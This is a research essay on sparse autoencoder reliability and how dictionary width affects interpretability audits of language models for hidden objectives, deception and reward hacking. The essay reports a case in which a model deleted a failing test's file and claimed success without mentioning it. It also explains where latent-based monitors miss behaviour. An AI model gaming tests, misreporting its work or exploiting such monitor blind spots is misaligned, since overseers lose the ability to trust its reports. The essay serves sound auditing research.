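The three latents are perpendicular and have length 1, so they would describe every point in the space as well as the axes do if activations could be negative. But their highest cosine similarity with any axis is 2/3, just below the 0.7 cutoff, so all three would count as unmatched even though the two SAEs' latents span the same space.

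Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one GPT-2 SAE occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. The main directions of that space also accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

The effect also appeared in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features shared a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found much the same plane.

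The GPT-2 evidence is less specific than this example might suggest. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the 768 dimensions, so the shared region is large. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

I think many unstable latents are spurious individually but carry real information as a group. A label such as "words starting with Tro" may describe one arbitrary direction in a region that the model uses for spelling. In that case, it would be wrong to count the latent as a separate feature, even though the model does represent something there.

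### What counts as the same latent

Some disagreement between seeds comes from the way researchers match latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never activate on the same token, or perpendicular directions and always activate together. A cutoff on the similarity of decoder directions alone therefore can't establish that two latents track the same thing.

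One-to-one matching also works poorly when a latent splits. Suppose one SAE has a punctuation latent, and another replaces it with a comma latent carrying 70% of its energy (average squared activation) and a period latent carrying 30%. If all three share a direction, the punctuation latent's activation similarity is √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with the comma latent and √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with the period latent. A cutoff of 0.7 would match the comma latent and leave the period latent unmatched.

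Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport instead, which divides each latent's energy among counterparts in the other SAE while keeping the total mismatch low. In the punctuation example, 70% of the broad latent's energy goes to commas and 30% to periods, so neither narrow latent looks spurious. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but that was only 55% of the second's energy, so the second evidently covered more than the first.

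As in the GPT-2 results, disagreement between seeds on three larger models, with 3,072 and 6,144 latents, was concentrated in weak or rarely active latents. Latents that together held 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch, while the strongest latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

### Making dictionaries more consistent

Part of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which has to guess the right code for each token in a single step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace it with a search for the best code. During training, their method repeats three steps:

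1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find the nonnegative code for each token that minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of activations.
2. Keep the latents that this selects, and recompute their strengths without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the error, with an extra penalty when latents active on the same token point in very similar directions.

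Width can badly affect ordinary SAEs, as Choi and colleagues showed with artificial data. They generated 768-dimensional activations from equally common features, with about 60 active at once. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the true and learned directions.

| Features | SAE with a penalty on activations | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
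| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The new method recovered the features almost perfectly at every size, including when some were much rarer than others. Across all methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (r = 0.90). This supports using agreement as a guide to recovery when the true features are unknown.

The new method's average similarity between seeds was 0.84 across two image models and two small language models. That is about 18% higher than the average for six SAE designs, but only 2% higher than the best of them. The gains were largest in the widest dictionaries, which had 16 times as many latents as dimensions. Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters, and the search makes training slower.

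Agreement between seeds can be misleading, though. Without the penalty on similar latents, agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but thousands of latents were near-duplicates. Even without duplicates, the consistent latents depended on dictionary width. A latent for golden retrievers in a narrow dictionary corresponded to six latents in a wider one, for details such as fur, tails and puppies. Agreement between seeds can't show whether the model represents each of these separately or the wider dictionary divided one feature.

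### Knockoffs

When an analyst searches thousands of latents for a link to some property, null models and new seeds don't limit the number of false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied Model-X knockoffs, a method designed for this. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that have no real link to the property.

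Enkhbayar looked for latents linked to whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, using an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. The method works as follows:

1. Record the latents' activations on labelled sentences. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because the next step needs more sentences than latents.
2. Create a fake copy, or knockoff, of each latent. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the analyst generates them without using the labels.
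3. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the real latents and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. For each latent, subtract the size of its knockoff's weight from the size of its own. Call the result W.
5. Choose a target rate q, and find the smallest cutoff t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

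6. Select every latent with W ≥ t.

The method works because a latent that adds no information is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The added 1 makes the estimate conservative and means that, with q = 0.1, the method must select at least ten latents or none.

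With q = 0.1, the cutoff was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. The target of 10% is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false.

The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. A useless latent may then not be interchangeable with its knockoff, and the true error rate could be above or below 10%. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would be a useful check. No latent would have a real link to the shuffled labels, so the method should select any latents in at most 10% of the repetitions.

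Some of the 383 rejected latents could match real features, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that they represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. A latent for French, for example, could match a real feature that has nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The method can also reject latents that are linked to the label, because it tests whether each one adds information beyond all the others. If two latents always activate together, neither adds anything once the classifier has the other. The first step also excluded more than 98% of the dictionary, including most rare latents, before any testing.

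### Which check catches which error

The table applies the three checks to four kinds of latent.

| Latent | Comparison with a random network | New seed | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to noise in the sample | Shows how well such latents can score, but doesn't identify them | Usually fails, especially on new data | Usually rejected, as are many real latents |
| "French legal text", when the model represents only the two parts | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass if the label concerns French or law |
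| Arbitrary direction in a space the model uses | Can pass | Fails | Can pass |
| One word, represented even without training | Looks the same as in a random network | Can pass | Can pass if the word predicts the label |

Replication is the best of these checks for noise, but changing only the seed isn't enough. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so an accidental pattern in that data could lead several SAEs to the same latent. Training on different text, as Peng and colleagues did with embedding models, is a stricter test.

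None of the three checks reliably catches an artefact of the objective. Every seed uses the same loss, and French occurs with legal text equally often in every run, so every SAE may learn the same latent combining the two. For example, in the GPT-2 tests, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable in SAEs that penalise the sum of activations, compared with 5–12% in TopK SAEs. But by Dorrell's argument, this penalty always favours merging a parent feature with its child.

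Knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict a label, not whether it matches a feature in the model, so they don't directly detect either error. They are useful once an analyst has a label and wants to limit chance associations between latents and that label.

To detect a latent that is an artefact of the training objective, an analyst has to change the objective, for example by training a Matryoshka SAE or using a different sparsity penalty on the same activations, and check whether the latent reappears. If "French legal text" appears only under a penalty that rewards merging, the penalty is the more likely explanation. If it also appears under other objectives, the evidence for a real feature is stronger, though all these methods assume that the model's features are sparse.

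## What size choices do to an audit

An audit here means a search of a model's internals for undesired goals, knowledge or behaviour. The auditor usually has only one dictionary and can rarely retrain it with other objectives, seeds or widths.

### How auditors use latents

Auditors usually work in three steps:

1. Collect suspect inputs and otherwise similar ordinary ones, and rank the latents by how much more active they are on the suspect inputs.
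2. Read the passages that activate the top latents most strongly, and guess what each latent tracks.
3. Turn a latent off, or add its direction to the model's activations, and check whether the behaviour changes.

Width affects all three steps. It determines how many latents are candidates for the top of the ranking, how narrow each one is, and how much of a behaviour disappears when the auditor turns one off.

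The best-known test of such a search is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. This is good evidence that audits can work, but we can't tell how much dictionary width mattered because the teams combined several tools.

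Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, ran a more controlled test. To avoid interpreting a new dictionary for each model, they trained one dictionary of 65,536 latents, the atlas, jointly on four language models. To audit a fifth model, they fitted only a new set of output directions, which predict its activations from the atlas's latents. They then trained a small SAE on the remaining error, which should contain whatever is specific to that model.

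They planted three objectives, one at a time, in Mistral and Qwen models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemaic astronomy, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked latents by the difference between suspect and control transcripts. The table shows the position of the first latent related to the planted objective. The crosscoder is a dictionary shared by two models.

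| Dictionary searched | Latents | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the error left by the atlas | 4,096 | 1 |
| Ordinary SAE on the altered model | 4,096 | 12 |
| Crosscoder | 4,096 | 9 |

Wu and Che attribute the gap to the structure of their method rather than to scale, but they report no tests at other widths, and the comparison isn't equal in size. The ordinary SAE used 4,096 latents, no more than the number of activation dimensions, to represent everything in Mistral, while the small SAE had an atlas of 65,536 latents to cover what the models share. The training text also differed. For the dessert brand, the small SAE trained on about 17,000 tokens, 59% of them from answers to the suspect prompts. The ordinary SAE trained on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly unrelated text. A dictionary learns a rare feature more easily when the feature is common in its training text, so the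 difference in text alone could explain much of the result.

An auditor who reads the top 20 latents would still find the objective at rank 12, although its rank varied a good deal between runs.

The size of the atlas affects what counts as unusual. Even for the models it was trained on, the atlas left 31–53% of the variance unexplained, so the error probably includes features that all the models share but the atlas missed. For Qwen, the unexplained share rose from 53% to 73% when Qwen was left out of the atlas's training. This increase supports Wu and Che's view that part of the error is specific to Qwen, but a latent found in the error could also be a shared feature that the atlas missed.

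### What system cards report

AI developers publish system cards describing how they tested a model before release. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE latents among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes their use in more detail. The description says that Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, but it doesn't give the SAE's width or a reason for choosing that width.

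The team used an automated search to pick latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It then sampled transcripts from training, recorded each latent's highest activation on each transcript, and flagged transcripts where that activation was above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" activated while the model searched a file system for its task's grading criteria.

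Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation that used a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation directly into a written explanation. It doesn't require choosing a number of latents, but its explanations can still be wrong. Anthropic warned in April that a similar tool, the activation verbalizer, may invent details.

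### False alarms

Suppose an auditor tests every latent for a difference between suspect and ordinary transcripts, and accepts any difference that chance would produce at most one time in a thousand. If no latent is linked to the suspect behaviour, a dictionary of 16,384 latents will give about 16 false positives on average, and one of 1,048,576 will give about 1,049. Correlations between latents don't change these averages, but they make false positives tend to occur together. The counts may be lower because some latents are dead or fire too rarely to pass the test.

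A chance hit can look convincing, since the latent may have a clear label and consistent examples. If one latent in 500 has a label that suggests deception or manipulation, the wider dictionary produces about two such hits by chance, while the narrower one has about a 3% chance of producing any.

The standard remedy is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false hit, each latent must then pass at about 0.000003 in the narrower dictionary and 0.00000005 in the wider one. To see what this requires, take 100 suspect and 100 ordinary transcripts, and a latent that is active on r of the suspect ones and none of the ordinary ones. If the r transcripts were a random selection from all 200, the chance that every one of them would be suspect is

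(100/200) · (99/199) · (98/198) · …, with r terms

| Test | Smallest r that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.001 for each latent | 10 |
| Corrected for 16,384 latents | 18 |
| Corrected for 1,048,576 latents | 23 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider therefore raises the number of transcripts required only from 18 to 23. Width does a great deal of harm here only when the auditor doesn't correct for it. An auditor who can tolerate a few false hits could use a less strict method, such as knockoffs.

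Correction doesn't help when the suspect inputs differ from the ordinary ones for some other reason. If they contain more computer code, latents for code will pass at any threshold, and a wider dictionary has more of these latents. In Wu and Che's test, the ordinary SAE's top six latents separated suspect from control transcripts about as strongly as the atlas method's top six did, even though the planted objective typically appeared further down its list.

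Continuous monitoring has a similar problem. A latent with a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts by design. If 50 such latents raise alarms independently, together they flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts, and 100 latents flag about 63%. Anthropic's later filtering removes many uninteresting cases, but it has more of them to remove when splitting has given each concept more latents to watch.

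### Misses

Splitting and absorption weaken the same test in the opposite way. Suppose the behaviour appears in 30 of the 100 suspect transcripts and in none of the ordinary ones.

| What the dictionary contains | Active on | Passes with 16,384 latents | Passes with 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete latent | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| A latent that has lost 40% of its cases to absorption | 18 | Barely | No |
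| Three narrower latents with equal shares | 10 each | No | No |

An auditor could detect the split behaviour by testing the three latents as a group. The auditor should form the groups before looking at which transcripts are suspect, because testing every possible group would produce chance hits again.

Random gaps in a latent do little harm to a monitor that needs only one strong activation per transcript. If a latent misses 40% of cases at random, it has about a 1% chance of missing five separate occurrences in one transcript. But absorption causes systematic gaps. If a deception latent doesn't activate on deception about test results because a narrower latent covers that case, the monitor misses every transcript of that kind, and the auditor may not know that the narrower latent exists.

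Sometimes auditors find no suitable latent. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was told to fix code that failed five tests without changing the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbalizer produced explanations about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, such as a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The SAE had latents for knowingly breaking rules and for possibly harmful actions, but the team found none for awareness of a grader. The team suspects that the SAEs "may simply not be large enough".

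That explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The instructions mentioned rewards for passing tests, so the verbalizer could have inferred a grader from the context. An SAE of adequate width could also have missed the feature because of its sparsity level or absorption. The team didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behaviour. Searching a wider SAE on the same activations would have been a useful check, though a second failure would not have proved the feature was absent.

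The more likely a dictionary is to find a feature that the model has, the more an unsuccessful search for that feature should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has some undesired feature, and suppose the search never finds a latent for that feature when the model lacks it.

| Chance of finding the feature if it exists | Suspicion after finding nothing |
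|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

For rare features, the chance may well be close to the value in the top row, and auditors seldom know what it is. A larger dictionary generally improves the chance, but not if its new latents mostly split common features.

### The best width depends on the job

The unlearning experiments by Hatua and colleagues suggest that no single width is best for everything, so developers probably can't ease auditors' concerns by adopting one standard width. The table gives selectivity, the ratio of intended to unintended damage, at each width they tested.

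| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

An auditor who tested several widths would choose the smallest dictionary on GPT-2 Small and the largest on Llama. A short sweep could also be misleading. On GPT-2 Large, doubling the width from 4K to 8K barely changed the score, but going from 8K to 16K nearly quadrupled it.

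Selectivity is a ratio, however, so it doesn't show the amount of damage. In Llama, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 8.2 on the text to forget with 4K latents and by 132.7 with 64K. On the text to keep, it rose by 3.0 with 4K and by 23.8 with 64K. The wider dictionary was more selective but did about eight times as much harm to knowledge the model should have kept. Someone with a strict limit on side effects might prefer the narrower one at the settings tested.

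Hatua and colleagues also changed the sparsity penalty along with width, except for Llama. For the GPT-2 models, they made it inversely proportional to width, so at 64K it was a sixteenth of its value at 4K. They also damped at most 500 latents, which is 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest. All the SAEs used the same older design, and all the tests used the same set of invented authors. The study therefore supports testing width on the model in question, but not a general rule that bigger models need bigger dictionaries.

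SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) similarly found that, across several tasks, wider SAEs did better on some measures and worse on others. When the task was to remove unwanted associations, the best width also depended on how many latents could be changed. With a small fixed limit, narrower SAEs did better when L0 was low because each latent accounted for more of the concept. With a limit of 500 latents, wider SAEs still had no clear advantage.

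The effect of width also depended on the layer. When Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on only a few latents, wider dictionaries always did worse at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but the results were mixed at layer 19. Matryoshka SAEs tolerate excess width better and did best on five of the eight measures at 65,000 latents, so they are probably the safer choice for an auditor who can't test many widths.

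### When the auditor already knows the concept

An auditor who knows what to look for and has labelled examples may not need a dictionary. A supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognize one concept. It has no dictionary size to choose, and it can't split the concept across several features.

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents didn't outperform those trained on the activations, including when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a standard probe and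 asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, and in practice contains less. A wider dictionary may reduce this loss but can't add information.

The advantage of probes is less certain in a real audit, where good labels are hard to get. To detect whether Claude Mythos Preview knew it was being tested, Anthropic built a direction from pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair openly describing the situation as a test. The result was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer. A probe trained on open statements may not detect an unspoken suspicion, so an auditor who replaces latents with probes still needs to check for misses.

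### Does a dictionary only need to suggest hypotheses?

Peng and colleagues draw a more favourable lesson from these comparisons, arguing that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify. In one of their examples, researchers use an SAE to find properties of news headlines that may attract readers. They then label the headlines for each property and test its link to readership directly. This test doesn't use the SAE latent again, so it can reveal whether the latent was unreliable.

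On this view, choosing the wrong width wastes time but needn't produce wrong conclusions. This reasoning works well for false alarms. If an auditor retests all 1,049 chance hits from the earlier example on new transcripts at the same 0.001 level, about one should pass. The new transcripts are essential because a latent selected for its activity on the old ones would look good on them again.

The argument is weaker for misses, because a test can reject a bad hypothesis but can't supply one that the dictionary never suggested. A narrow dictionary may also suggest a hypothesis too vague to test. Peng and colleagues describe a model that wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". A latent for rabbits was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. They point out that a latent for animals in general would have left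 it unclear whether the model had planned the rhyme.

Hidden properties of a model are also harder to check than headlines. Anyone can read a headline and decide whether it concerns a protest, but an auditor can't tell from a transcript whether the model represented a grader without mentioning it. The auditor has to rely on interventions or on another tool for reading activations, which may have its own errors.

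Interventions can confirm that a direction affects behaviour without showing that the latent matches a single feature. Adding the direction of a "French legal text" latent should make a model write more French legal text even if the model represents French and law separately. Controls matter too. Wu and Che eliminated all three planted objectives by subtracting a combination of six latents' directions while the model wrote. They report that answers to control prompts stayed free of the objectives, but those answers had been free of them before the intervention, so this check couldn't detect other damage. They acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic. Their separate test of political framing in Qwen included a more informative check, with prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to awareness of being tested, it compared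 the effects with those of directions built from irrelevant sentence pairs, which helps separate the effect of the concept from the effect of disturbing the model.

The hypothesis argument therefore justifies using a dictionary of uncertain size to find problems in a model, but not to declare the model free of them.

### What an audit should report

Wu and Che propose a template for reporting each finding. It covers the latents and their examples, the effects of interventions, the text used and the place in the model where they recorded activations. Width isn't on the list, nor is L0 or the number of latents searched. The evidence supports adding several items:

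- **The dictionary.** Give the width, L0, number of live latents, layer, training text and number of training tokens, along with the reason for the width. "It was the largest that fitted in memory" is a perfectly good reason to report. Without these details, nobody can judge which features the dictionary was likely to miss.
- **The search.** State how many latents the auditor tested, the threshold, any correction for multiple tests, and how many candidates someone actually read. A striking latent means much more if it was one of 20 candidates than if it was one of 1,000.
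- **Other dictionaries.** Repeat the search with at least one narrower and one wider dictionary, keeping L0 suitable for each, and say which findings reappear. A new seed and a different objective are useful additional checks. Disagreement doesn't prove that a finding is false, but it should lower confidence in its exact label.
- **Confirmation.** Test the finding on new transcripts, and compare interventions with irrelevant directions of the same size. Measure unrelated abilities as well as the target behaviour.
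- **Known features.** Plant features in copies of the model, or choose ones that a probe can already detect, and report how many the search finds. They should be about as rare in the dictionary's training text as the features that worry the auditor.

The last item takes the most work, but it is the only one that lets an auditor measure how informative a negative result is. Small tests still leave considerable uncertainty. If a search finds all 20 planted features, the true miss rate for similar features could still be as high as 14%, because a search with that miss rate would find all 20 about one time in 20. Features that a model learned in ordinary training, or has an incentive to conceal, may also be harder to find than planted ones.
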